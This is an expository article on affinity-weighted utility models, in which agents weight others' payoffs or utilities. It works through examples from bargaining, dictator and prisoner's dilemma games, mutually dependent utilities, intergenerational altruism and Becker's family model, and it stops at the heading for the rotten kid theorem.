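# Affinity-weighted utility: how caring about close and similar others changes an agent's choices

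## What does it mean to count another person's utility in your own?

Affinity-weighted utility is a model in which an agent's utility is its own payoff plus a weighted sum of outcomes for everyone else. The weights represent how much the agent cares about each person, and are larger for those who are close or similar to it. A payoff is what a person receives, usually money or consumption, before counting any concern for others. Economists use such models to study families, charity and voting, and game theorists use them to study how a group fares when its members care about one another. Biologists use a nearly identical expression for relatives, with the degree of kinship as the weight.

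In economics, utility is a number assigned to each option so that the option a person would choose gets the higher number. In Friedman's example from *The Economics of Altruism*, if bundle of goods A has a higher utility for someone than bundle B, that person will choose A over B. This definition doesn't require the person to be selfish. In *Rational Fools*, a critique of how economists used the idea, Sen (1977) pointed out that anyone who chooses consistently will appear to maximise utility, whether "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". The definition rules out only inconsistency, such as picking x over y and then promptly y over x with no change of taste. Saying that people maximise utility therefore means little without specifying what their utility depends on.

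### The formula and a gift

The basic version is

$$U_i = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $i$ is the person making the choice and $j$ ranges over everyone else. Their payoffs are $x_i$ and $x_j$. The weight $w_{ij}$ is how much one unit of $j$'s payoff counts for $i$, relative to one unit of $i$'s own. A person's weight on their own payoff is 1. This only sets the scale, because multiplying every term by the same positive number doesn't change any decision.

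If $i$ puts a positive weight on $j$'s payoff, $i$ will give up some of its own payoff to increase $j$'s. If the weight is zero, $j$'s payoff has no influence on what $i$ does. A negative weight expresses envy or spite, and $i$ will give up some of its own payoff to reduce $j$'s. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) studies the special case in which everyone puts the same weight on everyone else, and caps that weight at 1, where people value each other's payoffs as much as their own.

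Suppose Ana can give up 3 units of utility so that someone else gains 10. If she gives that person's utility a weight of $w$, her total utility changes by $-3 + 10w$, which is positive only if $w$ exceeds 0.3. If her weights are 0.5 for her brother, 0.2 for a colleague and 0.05 for a stranger, she will make the sacrifice for her brother but not for the other two.

| Recipient | Weight | Change in Ana's utility | Does she give? | Benefit needed before she will pay 3 |
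|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brother | 0.5 | −3 + 5 = +2 | Yes | More than 6 |
| Colleague | 0.2 | −3 + 2 = −1 | No | More than 15 |
| Stranger | 0.05 | −3 + 0.5 = −2.5 | No | More than 60 |

Ana will give up $c$ to provide someone with a benefit $b$ when the weight she gives that person satisfies $w > c/b$. Because the terms add up, she may make a sacrifice for a group even if she gives each member little weight. For example, she will give up 3 if seven strangers each get 10, since $7 \times 0.05 \times 10 = 3.5$. If she gives a rival a weight of −0.2, she will give up 3 to inflict any loss greater than 15 on that rival.

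The weights need not be mutual, so Ana may care about a colleague who doesn't care about her at all. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, an essay that works through the same formula, treats the weights as a matrix with one row and one column per person. Its example is a mother who puts a weight of ½ on her partner and on each of her children, and one ten-thousandth on everybody else, so she cares just enough about people in general to give her life for ten thousand of them. The essay also lists genetic relatedness, steps in a network of friends, physical distance, and similarity of mind as things the weights could depend on. Economists have proposed exact formulas for some of these.

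### Payoff, private utility and corrected utility

The basic formula treats 100 dollars as worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. Replacing each payoff with its private utility removes that assumption. Private utility is the value a person gets from their own payoff, apart from any concern for others. A person maximises their corrected utility, which is their private utility plus the weighted terms for other people. In the gift example, private utility equals payoff, and the table shows changes in Ana's corrected utility.

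The difference matters in an example from the *Gentle primer*, where ten million rich people live in one country and ten million poor people live outside it. The rich are a hundred times wealthier, and private utility is the logarithm of wealth, so a transfer of 100 dollars gives a poor person about a hundred times the private utility that a rich person loses. A rich citizen who puts the same weight on everyone else's utility will donate alone only if that weight is above 1/100. Suppose parliament instead considers a law that makes every rich citizen send 100 dollars to a different poor person. The citizen still personally loses only 100 dollars but now counts ten million gains, each about a hundred times as large as that loss in utility, and so supports the law at any weight above roughly one in a billion. A citizen whose weight falls between these two thresholds can therefore refuse to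 donate alone and vote for foreign aid without hypocrisy.

Adding the terms for one's own utility and other people's is itself an assumption. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) relies on Peter Fishburn's 1965 result that an expected-utility maximiser's function can be written as a sum of one part for their own outcome and one for other people's if and only if they don't care how the two are correlated. Suppose one coin flip gives Ana and her brother either 10 each or nothing each, while another gives 10 to one of them and nothing to the other. Each has an even chance of 10 in both lotteries, so the formula ranks them equally. Many people would prefer the first, and models of inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs, depart from the simple sum to allow for that.

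Ana's concern for her brother can be payoff-based, meaning she cares about what he receives, or utility-based, meaning she cares about his corrected utility, which includes his concern for third parties. Ana's friend Clara, for example, puts a weight of 0.5 on Ana and none on Ana's brother. If Ana gives up 3 so that her brother gets 10, her payoff falls by 3 but her corrected utility rises by 2. Clara is therefore worse off by 1.5 and opposes the gift if her concern is payoff-based, but she is better off by 1 and welcomes it if her concern is utility-based.

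Both kinds of concern appear in the literature, under confusing names. Mori uses the payoff-based kind, which economists call paternalistic because it lets one person want an outcome for another that the other does not want. Mori cites an experiment in which donors preferred giving people a health treatment to giving them cash. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (2023) uses the utility-based kind, with individuals who care about other people's well-being and are not directly affected by what those people do. Ray and Vohra's *Games of Love and Hate* (2020) also uses the utility-based kind, but calls it "payoff-based externalities" because it defines a player's payoff to include concern for others.

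### Edgeworth's coefficient and the common unit

Edgeworth (1881) used this formula in *Mathematical Psychics* to study bargaining between two traders, X and Y, whose own utilities are $P$ and $\Pi$. A sympathetic X maximises $P + \lambda\Pi$, where $\lambda$ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy", and a sympathetic Y maximises $\Pi + \mu P$. Selfish traders may settle anywhere on the contract curve, the set of bargains from which neither can gain unless the other loses. Sympathy removes both ends of the curve, where one trader takes nearly everything, because even that trader would prefer to give a little back. As the coefficients rise, the curve narrows towards the bargain with the greatest total utility.

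Affinity was also part of the idea from the start. In an appendix, Edgeworth described a person for whom a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction", and supposed that the fraction shrinks as what he called the "social distance" between them grows. Although his economics began from self-interest, he judged the typical person of his century to be "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian". Gary Becker later built a theory of the family on an altruist of this sort. In *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, Capraro and Perc (2021) write that John Ledyard, in 1994, was the first to formally use such a function to explain behaviour in one-shot experiments.

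To add $\lambda\Pi$ to $P$ in Edgeworth's sum, one has to express the two traders' utilities in a common unit, a difficulty he saw clearly. Choices alone do not supply that unit. Expected-utility theory fixes a person's utility only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If an analyst measures the brother's utility in units a hundred times smaller, the numbers become a hundred times larger, and Ana's weight must drop from 0.5 to 0.005 to describe the same behaviour. A weight of 0.5 therefore has no meaning unless the units of both utilities are specified.

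When payoffs are sums of money, money itself provides the unit, which is one reason experimenters use it. For pleasures, Edgeworth proposed the smallest increase a person can notice, and took as an axiom that all such increases are equal, whoever feels them. He offered no proof and claimed only that the rule was practical. He argued that comparing one's own pleasures at different times is difficult in the same way, yet few people think it impossible. Mori argues that people already make these comparisons implicitly whenever they give to one charity rather than another, so their choices can inform the weights that society uses. Dziewulski and Wozny (2026) avoid adding utilities. They describe an altruist by a rule that takes another person's preferences as input and returns the altruist's own. This approach is more general, but it lacks the single number that makes Ana's threshold of 0.3 easy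 to compute.

### Sympathy and commitment

A weighted sum does not cover every reason for helping someone. Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy, because your own welfare depends on theirs. If it leaves you no worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Sympathy fits the formula because another person's gain raises your corrected utility directly. Commitment separates people's choices from their welfare, so a number that summarises their choices no longer measures their welfare.

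A committed person who chooses consistently still has a utility function in the thin sense described above, but that doesn't give her a single weight on another person's utility that holds from one choice to the next. Suppose Ana pays 3 to keep a promise. If the other person gains 10, an observer will infer that she gives that person's utility a weight above 0.3. If the gain is only 4 and she still pays, the inferred weight must be above 0.75. If she made no promise and keeps her money, the weight appears to be low, even though the recipient is the same.

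Sen called action from sympathy egoistic "in an important sense", since the sympathiser is pleased by other people's pleasure. Peacock (2019) qualifies this claim in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*. Sympathy can be a feeling that leads to no action, as when Ana hears that her brother has won a prize, and then there is no action to call egoistic. When she does act, her own satisfaction may be a by-product of helping him rather than her goal. Peacock concludes that commitment differs from sympathy in the reason behind the choice, not in the welfare the chooser expects from it. The formula has no term for reasons, so a positive weight is compatible with either account of why Ana is glad.

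### Games and equilibria

Many of the questions about weights arise when several people choose at once. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no one gains by changing only their own choice. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available change makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. To apply either definition, we have to decide what "gain" and "better off" refer to. Jamison, an economist who worked at the Boston Federal Reserve, notes that game theorists tend to take players' final preferences as given and seldom ask how these differ from the payoffs. With affinity weights, they do differ. People choose by corrected utility, so it determines the equilibrium, but an outside observer may want to judge the result by payoffs or private utility.

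In an example from the *Gentle primer*, two parents consider splitting the cost of a toy that adds 10 to their child's private utility and subtracts 9 from each parent's. Each parent puts a weight of 1 on the child and none on the other parent. Each parent's corrected utility therefore rises by 1 and the child's by 10, so all three favour the purchase, even though total private utility falls by 8.

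The dictator game is one of three games that recur in the experiments. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. If private utility equals money, a dictator with a weight below 1 gives nothing and one with a weight above 1 gives everything. If private utility is the logarithm of the money received, a dictator with weight $w$ gives a share of $w/(1+w)$, which is a third of the sum for a weight of 0.5. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022), a review of such experiments, reports that real dictators tend to cluster at zero and at an equal split. Under the logarithmic version, a cluster at the equal split would require many people to value an anonymous stranger exactly as much as themselves. It seems likelier that they follow a rule of equal division. The review also describes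 dictators who would pay a dollar to avoid playing at all, which leaves the recipient with nothing. If someone prefers more money to less, no utility function over payoffs alone can explain why they would give when made to play but pay to avoid playing. Their giving looks more like a response to a felt obligation.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder offered 2 out of 10 has a corrected utility of $2 + 8w$ from accepting and zero from rejecting, so they reject the offer only if $w$, the weight they put on the proposer's utility, is below −0.25. Responders often reject low offers. A person who gives money away in the dictator game but rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game would need a positive weight in the first game and a negative weight in the second.

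The prisoner's dilemma has two players who each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The table lists Ana's payoff first and her brother's second.

| | Brother cooperates | Brother defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A selfish player gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would do better if they cooperated. Ana's weight of 0.5 changes her choice only when her brother defects. She then loses 1 by cooperating and he gains 4, so any weight above 1/4 is enough for her to cooperate. If he cooperates, she still defects, because cooperating would lose her 2 and gain him 3, which requires a weight above 2/3.

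### Four meanings of stability

The word "stable" has four senses in this field, and a result about one rarely establishes another. An equilibrium is stable if people's incentives push them back after a small departure from it. Milchtaich uses this sense and distinguishes it from the evolutionary stability of altruism. A preference is evolutionarily stable if rare carriers of a different preference cannot displace it. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* applies that test to whole utility functions, so selection acts directly on players' preferences and only indirectly on their actions. A division of people into groups can be stable in two senses, either because no single person wants to leave for another group or because no set of people does.

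In the remaining sense, a person's utility depends directly on other people's utilities. If Ana's utility depends on her brother's and his on hers, good luck for her raises his utility, which raises hers again, and so on. Ray and Vohra call such a system coherent when, for every set of actions, the utilities stay bounded and have exactly one solution. Without coherence, utilities may grow without bound or have several solutions, leaving no definite $U_i$ for anyone to maximise.

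## What happens when everyone's utility depends on everyone else's?

The echo between Ana and her brother dies away if their weights are small enough, and simple algebra gives the utilities at which it settles. Let $x_1$ be Ana's payoff and $x_2$ her brother's. She puts a weight of $a$ on his corrected utility, and he puts a weight of $b$ on hers. To keep the numbers simple, private utility equals payoff. Their utilities are then

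$$u_1 = x_1 + a\,u_2, \qquad u_2 = x_2 + b\,u_1$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $u_1 = x_1 + a x_2 + ab\,u_1$. Collecting the $u_1$ terms, and doing the same for her brother, produces the reduced form, in which each utility depends only on payoffs:

$$u_1 = \frac{x_1 + a\,x_2}{1-ab}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{x_2 + b\,x_1}{1-ab}$$

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and Ana receives 3. In every round of the table, each person reacts to the other's utility from the previous round.

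| Round | Change in Ana's utility | Change in her brother's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 3.94 | 1.875 |
| Limit | 4 | 2 |

When an increase in Ana's utility raises her brother's, his increase raises hers again by $ab = 0.25$ times as much. Her increases add up to $3(1 + 0.25 + 0.25^2 + \dots) = 4$, which matches the formula. With positive weights, the sum is finite only if $ab$ is below 1.

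Mutual dislike amplifies a gain in the same way. If both weights are −0.5, Ana's gain of 3 lowers her brother's utility, which raises hers further, so hers again rises by 4 in total while his falls by 2. If she likes him and he dislikes her, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5, his loss reduces her gain, and her utility rises by only 2.4.

### When the echo does not settle

If each person's utility is 1 plus the other's, no pair of numbers works, because each utility would have to exceed the other by 1. If both start at zero and are repeatedly recalculated, they rise by 1 each time without end. Both weights are exactly 1, so the formula would require dividing by zero. Ray and Vohra take this example from the economist David Pearce.

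If each utility is instead the square root of the other's, there are two solutions: both people at 0, or both at 1. This example comes from Vásquez and Weretka (2020), *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games*, which studies players whose moods affect one another. Two people who love each other could both be happy or both be unhappy in otherwise identical circumstances. If they repeatedly react to each other, two people who start at 0.01 move to 0.1, then to about 0.32 and 0.56, and on towards the happier solution at 1, but two who start at exactly 0 stay there. Vásquez and Weretka allow such cases. They define an equilibrium for games of this kind and show that at least one always exists and that, exceptional cases aside, the number of equilibria is finite.

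Pearce's other example is stranger, because it has exactly one solution and the solution makes no sense. If both weights are 2, then $ab = 4$ and the formula becomes

$$u_1 = -\frac{x_1 + 2x_2}{3}$$

If two people enjoy their own payoffs and each gives the other's utility a weight of 2, they would apparently be happier with less. When each receives 1, solving the equations gives each a utility of −1. Pearce instead traced the reactions to a loss. If Ana loses 1, her brother's utility falls by 2, hers falls by a further 4, and the decline continues without end. He wrote that the algebraic solution "does not correspond to any plausible dynamic adjustment story". *Altruism and Markets* (Ligon 1995) records two descriptions of what happens once the product of the weights reaches 1, Casey Mulligan's "One guy sniffs a flower and the world explodes" and Miles Kimball's "Hall of Mirrors".

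Large weights alone do not make the utilities ill-defined. With payoff-based weights of 2, Ana would maximise $x_1 + 2x_2$ and her brother $x_2 + 2x_1$. Each would want the other to have the larger share, but both utilities would be well defined. Even a utility-based weight of 3 causes no problem if the other person's weight is 0.2, because the product of the two weights is only 0.6.

### Limits and fixed points

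Whether Pearce's couple have utilities at all depends on the definition. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses a fixed point, which is a set of utilities that satisfies all the equations at once. Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, uses the rounds themselves. Each player $i$ starts with a utility equal to a base payoff $v_i$, and in round $n$ revises it to

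$$u_i^{\,n} = f(v_i,\, u_{-i}^{\,n-1};\, \theta_i)$$

where $u_{-i}^{\,n-1}$ stands for the other players' utilities in the previous round and $\theta_i$ for how much $i$ cares about them. The player's final utility is the limit of this sequence. Jamison calls $f$ a synergistic utility function if the limit always exists and $f$ meets four further conditions:

- Utility rises with one's own payoff.
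- Another player's utility always pushes one's own in the same direction, or has no effect.
- One possible type of player is purely selfish.
- If all the inputs are zero, so is the output.

When $f$ is continuous, the limit is also a fixed point, so the formula for $u_1$ remains a valid shortcut. But a fixed point is not always a limit. With weights of 2 and payoffs of 1, the fixed point is −1 for each player, while the utilities grow without bound from round to round. Jamison regards this as a reason to prefer the limit. A system can also have several fixed points, but a sequence has at most one limit.

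Ana's equation has to include her own payoff rather than her own utility. If her utility $u_1$ were the average of itself and her brother's utility $u_2$, then $u_1 = 0.5u_1 + 0.5u_2$, which reduces to $u_1 = u_2$. Her payoff would then have no direct effect on her utility.

The two definitions can also give different results when one person loves and the other hates. Suppose Ana puts a weight of 2 on her brother and he puts −2 on her. At the fixed point, an extra unit for Ana raises her utility by 0.2, which looks reasonable. In the rounds, however, her utility goes from 1 to −3 to 13, and the swings keep growing. *Affective interdependence and welfare* allows this case, since its condition for two people is only that $ab$ be below 1, which rules out feelings that reinforce each other too strongly. It also acknowledges that the slightest misjudgement of the other person's mood would carry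 the pair away from the solution. Jamison's position is the better one here if the rounds represent something people actually go through, but the fixed point is enough if the equations only describe mutually consistent attitudes.

### Larger groups

For any number of people, put the weights in a matrix $A$, with one row for each person who cares, one column for each person they care about, and zeros on the diagonal. The equations become $u = x + Au$, and their solution is

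$$u = (I-A)^{-1}x = (I + A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots)\,x$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series is the rounds of reaction written out, and it is valid when they converge. $A$ holds the direct weights, $A^2$ holds the effects that pass through one intermediary, $A^3$ those that pass through two, and so on.

Bergstrom showed that the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices describes the well-behaved systems, in which payoffs determine everyone's utility uniquely. In the simplest case, $I-A$ has a dominant diagonal if the absolute values of each person's weights on everyone else add up to less than 1. A one-unit rise in everyone else's utility then changes a person's own utility by less than one unit, so each round of effects is smaller than the one before. The general definition lets the analyst choose a separate unit for each person's utility before adding up the weights.

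When no weight is negative, this is equivalent to the Hawkins–Simon condition, which economists devised for industries that use one another's products. If making steel takes coal and mining coal takes steel, the economy can produce a surplus only if mining a ton of coal uses less than a ton of coal, including the coal used to make the steel. Similarly, a one-unit rise in a person's happiness must add less than one further unit to their own happiness through its effect on other people. When the condition holds, the inverse matrix contains no negative numbers, so a higher payoff for one person never lowers anyone's utility, whereas it did for Pearce's couple.

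The choice of units matters for the pair with weights of 3 and 0.2. If the analyst measures the brother's utility in units a quarter of the size, the weights become 0.75 and 0.8. Their product is still 0.6 and the siblings behave the same way, but both weights are now below 1. *Affective interdependence and welfare* points out that Ray and Vohra's condition for coherence requires both weights in a linear pair to lie between −1 and 1. The condition therefore rejects this pair in the original units and accepts it in the new ones.

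A group's utilities can fail to settle even when each pair's would. If three friends each put 0.5 on both of the others, every pair has a product of 0.25 and would settle alone. But with all three together, each person's weights add up to 1, and the three equations have no solution unless the payoffs happen to sum to zero. In the *Gentle primer*, a mother puts ½ on her partner and on each of her children. If she has two children and all four put ½ on one another's corrected utilities, each person's weights add up to 1.5. For the utilities to settle in a family of four with equal weights, each weight must be below one third.

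Bergstrom also identified which changes to a system preserve everyone's preferences over allocations, the possible divisions of goods among people. Relabelling one person's utility preserves them only if everyone else's equations are adjusted to match. If the analyst doubles Ana's utility, her brother's weight on it must fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Her own equation becomes $u_1 = 2x_1 + u_2$, and both siblings choose as before. If his weight stays at 0.5, the reduced form gives him a utility of $2(x_1 + x_2)$, and he cares as much about her payoff as about his own. The same holds for nonlinear relabellings, such as taking logarithms, provided they preserve the order of the options and every equation that mentions Ana's utility first converts the new number back to the old one.

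Outside the linear case, having every weight below 1 does not guarantee a solution. *Affective interdependence and welfare* gives an example with two altruists in which, at one pair of actions, the equations amount to

$$u_1 = u_2 + e^{-u_2}, \qquad u_2 = u_1 + e^{-u_1}$$

for positive utilities. An extra unit of one person's utility always adds less than a unit to the other's, but the amount gets closer and closer to 1 as they become happier. Each utility would have to exceed the other by some positive amount, which is impossible. Hajime Hori's remedy, published in 2001, was to require either that the Hawkins–Simon condition hold with a fixed margin everywhere or that the utility functions themselves be bounded.

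### Friends of friends

Clara puts a weight of 0.5 on Ana's corrected utility and no weight on the utility of Ana's brother. Ana puts 0.5 on him, and for now he cares only about himself. Writing C, A and B for Clara, Ana and the brother, the equations are

$$u_B = x_B, \qquad u_A = x_A + 0.5\,x_B, \qquad u_C = x_C + 0.5\,u_A = x_C + 0.5\,x_A + 0.25\,x_B$$

Clara now puts a weight of 0.25 on Ana's brother's payoff. This explains why she welcomed Ana's gift to him: she loses 1.5 through Ana's payoff and gains 2.5 through his. Weights multiply along a chain, so if each person puts 0.5 on the next, someone three steps away gets a weight of one eighth. Two negative weights multiply to a positive one, so Clara would also value the payoff of her enemy's enemy. If Clara's weight on Ana and Ana's weight on her brother were both −0.5, Clara's weight on the brother would again be 0.25.

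It is less obvious that Clara would do anything for him herself. The reduced form implies that she would give up 2 to provide him with 10. *Affective interdependence and welfare* objects that this has a person "seeing through" her friend's utility and calculating her indirect interest in someone she may never have heard of. It proposes instead an affective equilibrium, in which each person takes the others' utilities as given, chooses the best action for themselves, and turns out to be right about how everyone feels. Clara needs to notice only how Ana is doing. The difference matters most when the reduced form implies that people will help strangers. An acquired weight more plausibly describes what Clara would be glad to hear about than what she would make a sacrifice for.

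Loops make the acquired weights larger. Let Ana, her brother and Clara each put 0.25 on the corrected utility of each of the others. If $S$ is the sum of their utilities and $X$ the sum of their payoffs, adding the three equations gives $S = X + 0.5S$, so $S = 2X$. Substituting this into Ana's equation gives

$$u_A = 1.2\,x_A + 0.4\,x_B + 0.4\,x_C$$

Relative to her own payoff, each of the others counts for $0.4/1.2$, or one third. Ana will now give up 3 so that her brother gains 10, since that gift requires a weight above 0.3. She would refuse if 0.25 were a payoff-based weight. When $n$ people all put $w$ on one another's utilities, the reduced-form weight is

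$$\frac{w}{1-(n-2)w}$$

In a group of ten, a weight of $w = 0.1$ on each other person's utility becomes a reduced-form weight of 0.5 on that person's payoff. As $w$ approaches the value at which the system stops being coherent, the reduced-form weight approaches 1, the weight each person puts on their own payoff.

### Would anyone notice the difference?

With two people, utility-based altruism leads to the same choices as payoff-based altruism. The factor $1/(1-ab)$ only rescales Ana's utility, so she acts as she would with a payoff-based weight of $a$. Ligon, who calls the payoff-based kind "naive" and the utility-based kind "sophisticated", concludes that economists lose little by studying only the naive kind.

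The brother's feelings therefore don't affect what Ana will sacrifice for him. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, a weight above 2/3 makes her cooperate whatever he does, even if he cares nothing for her. Jamison contrasts this result with the economist Julio Rotemberg's claim that either player cooperates only when both feel altruistic towards each other.

Part of Ligon's argument carries over to larger groups. The reduced form is a list of weights on payoffs, so an observer cannot tell from choices among allocations whether Ana has a utility-based weight of 0.25 on each of two others or a payoff-based weight of one third. But the observer could tell by comparing her choices before and after someone else's feelings change. Suppose Clara stops caring about Ana and Ana's brother, while they go on caring about her and each other. If Ana's concern is payoff-based, she still weights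 her brother's payoff at one third. If it is utility-based, her weight on his payoff falls to 0.25, because Clara's utility no longer rises with his, and her weight on Clara's payoff falls to 0.3125. With these utility-based weights, Ana will now refuse to give up 3 so that her brother gains 10, but will still do it for Clara.

The sign of the weights matters too. Suppose Clara cares only about Ana's payoff and not about the brother's. One can still write her utility in utility-based terms, but only by giving her a weight of −0.25 on his utility to cancel what reaches her through Ana's. If negative weights are ruled out, utility-based concern in any coherent group requires Clara's weight on the brother's payoff to be at least her weight on Ana's payoff multiplied by Ana's weight on his. Failing this test would rule out utility-based concern, but passing it wouldn't prove it, since Clara might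 simply be fond of him.

David Bell and Ralph Keeney (2009) object to utility-based concern for a different reason. They propose that an altruist should count only the value other people get from their own outcomes, because counting their altruism as well leads to double counting and endless comparisons. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, reply that the comparisons can usually be reduced to functions of each person's own outcomes, and they prove results on when this works. They also argue that counting another person's full utility respects that person's preferences more faithfully and may be easier to ask about. When two people go out to dinner, one may find it more natural to judge how happy the other is overall than to separate out the other's enjoyment of the food. Double counting is harmless for two people because it only rescales their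 utilities. In a group of three it raises the weights, as one would expect if people are glad when their friends are glad for someone else.

Simon and colleagues require Ana and her brother to agree on how improvements in his well-being compare, a condition they call midvalue consistency. If Ana thinks that going from 0 to 40 dollars would be as big an improvement for him as going from 40 to 100, he has to think so too. Otherwise, her altruism and his own preferences would rest on different measures of how well off he is.

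### Parents, children and later generations

A family line is a chain of friends that never ends. Let $x_t$ be the private utility of generation $t$, and suppose each generation adds $b$ times its children's corrected utility to its own. The present generation's utility is then

$$U_0 = x_0 + b\,x_1 + b^2 x_2 + b^3 x_3 + \dots$$

which is the usual way of discounting the future by a constant factor. Each generation cares directly only about the next, yet remote descendants count.

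An endless chain also allows solutions that a finite one does not. With $b = 0.5$, every equation still holds if we add 1 to the present generation's utility, 2 to its children's, 4 to its grandchildren's and so on, because each addition is half the next. Yet nobody consumes more. Fels and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*, find a growing term of this kind in their solution and discard it because it does not depend on consumption. Bergstrom dealt with the general problem by extending the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to matrices with infinitely many rows, where unrestricted matrix algebra can fail.

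Miles Kimball (1987) let people care about their parents as well:

$$U_t = x_t + a\,U_{t-1} + b\,U_{t+1}$$

The system is well behaved if $a + b$ is below 1. With a weight of 0.15 on parents and 0.6 on children, the reduced-form weights are 2/3 for children, 4/9 for grandchildren, and 1/6 for parents. Children count for more than 0.6 because a gain to them also pleases the grandchildren, who care about their own parents, and the grandchildren's pleasure makes the children happier. A woman and her grandchild agree about how to divide resources among the generations from the grandchild onwards, since both discount by 2/3 at each step. They disagree about how much should go to each of them and to the generation in between. Hori and Kanaya (1989) extended the model to generations whose concerns combine in ways other than addition. Pearce studied generations that share a fixed stock of goods and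 found that love between them doesn't generally prevent an inefficient division.

A grandmother may also care about her granddaughter directly, and not only because her son does. Galperti and Strulovici (2017), in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, start from axioms about how a generation ranks streams of consumption and derive

$$U_0 = x_0 + \sum_{t \ge 1} \alpha^t\, G(U_t)$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and $G$ is an increasing function. Take $\alpha = 0.4$ and let $G$ leave utilities unchanged. The grandmother puts 0.4 on her son's corrected utility and 0.16 on her granddaughter's. Her reduced-form weight on her son's private utility is 0.4, but her weight on her granddaughter's is 0.32: 0.16 directly and another 0.16 through her son. The next generation counts for 0.256. After the first step, each weight is 0.8 times the one before.

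This makes the generations disagree about how much each should sacrifice for the next. The grandmother will give up a unit of her own private utility only if her son gains more than 2.5. She thinks he should give up a unit whenever his daughter gains more than 1.25, but he, like her, requires a gain of more than 2.5. For any gain between 1.25 and 2.5, she wants him to make a sacrifice that she would have refused in his place. Economists call this pattern present bias and often treat it as a lapse in rationality. Galperti and Strulovici show that it follows from direct concern for the utility of all later generations, and they argue that this weakens the case for paternalistic policies meant to correct it. When $G$ is linear, as here, their model is the quasi-hyperbolic discounting that other economists use to describe impatience within one person's life. The derivation assumes that the present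 generation evaluates its descendants' lives with its own utility function, which may not match the preferences of people born centuries from now.

In a paper that draws on their 1968 work, Fels and Zeckhauser reached the same pattern of weights without the axioms. They compared concern for later generations' full utilities, which they call total altruism, with an ideal from Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on saving. Under Ramsey's ideal, a generation weighs itself against its children as it weighs any later generation against the next. In the grandmother's case that would require 0.4 to equal 0.8, and they prove that no choice of weights in their model satisfies the ideal. But that result depends on direct concern for every later generation. The simple chain, in which each generation cares directly only about its children's full utility, does meet Ramsey's ideal.

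The ceiling on sympathy reappears in Fels and Zeckhauser's basic model. They want the weights on later generations to shrink over time, which happens only if a generation's weights on all the others' utilities add up to less than 1. If generations also care about their ancestors, the weights on ancestors and descendants together must stay below this limit, which leaves less for each. Above the limit, the solutions oscillate from one generation to the next.

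The direction of the bias depends on which relatives people care about. In *Future-biased intergenerational altruism*, Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2017) find future bias, the opposite of present bias, when generations overlap and people care about the well-being of their immediate ancestors and descendants. Impatience then increases with distance into the future, so governments that represent the people now alive conflict with later governments. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that this conflict can give a government a reason to establish and sustain a pay-as-you-go pension system.

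## Does an altruistic parent make selfish children cooperate?

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, concluded that a family may cooperate even when only one member cares about the others. If that person, whom Becker called the head of the family, gives money to all the others, even selfish members will do whatever makes the family as a whole richest. Becker called this the "rotten kid" theorem. The result depends on how the head decides what to give.

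### The parent's budget

Becker counted other people's circumstances among a person's resources. Social income, as he defined it, is a person's money income plus the value to them of their social environment. For a parent who can give money to a child at no cost, it is simply the two incomes added together. Let $y_p$ and $y_k$ be the incomes of parent and child, $c_p$ and $c_k$ what they consume, and $G$ the gift. Then $c_p = y_p - G$ and $c_k = y_k + G$, and adding these gives the parent's budget line:

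$$c_p + c_k = y_p + y_k$$

The parent divides the family's total income much as a shopper divides a budget between two goods that each cost 1. In the best division, an extra unit of money adds the same amount to the parent's corrected utility whether the parent or the child spends it.

Suppose the parent maximises $\ln c_p + 0.5 \ln c_k$, where $c_p$ and $c_k$ are the parent's and child's consumption. The parent has an income of 100 and the child has 20. The parent's best gift makes $1/c_p = 0.5/c_k$, so the child consumes half as much as the parent. Their combined income is 120, so the parent gives the child 20, which leaves the parent with 80 and the child with 40.

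If 10 of income moves from the parent to the child, their incomes become 90 and 30, but the total is still 120 and the parent still likes 80 and 40 best. The gift falls by 10 and nobody's consumption changes. Income neutrality means that, as long as the parent is giving, it makes no difference which of them receives the income. If 30 moves instead, the incomes are 70 and 50. The parent would like to take 10 back but can't, so the gift is zero and each consumes their own income.

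Becker concluded from this that if a government borrows to cut taxes today and leaves the next generation to repay the debt, parents who plan to leave bequests will increase them by the amount their children will owe, and neither generation's consumption will change. He also concluded that the head insures the family. If the child in the example loses 12, the gift rises from 20 to 28, so the child consumes only 4 less and the parent 8 less.

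Gifts should also be very sensitive to the giver's income. When the parent's income rises by 10 per cent, from 100 to 110, the gift rises by a sixth, from 20 to 23.3, but the child's consumption rises by only a twelfth. Becker thought this explained why spending on children's education rises so steeply with parental income. He found the same pattern in charity, citing estimates that American donors in 1962 with 1 per cent more income gave 1.3 to 3.1 per cent more, depending on their income class. He also cited evidence that people give less when recipients' incomes rise, which one wouldn't expect if donors cared only about the act of giving, the motive economists now call warm glow.

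### The rotten kid theorem

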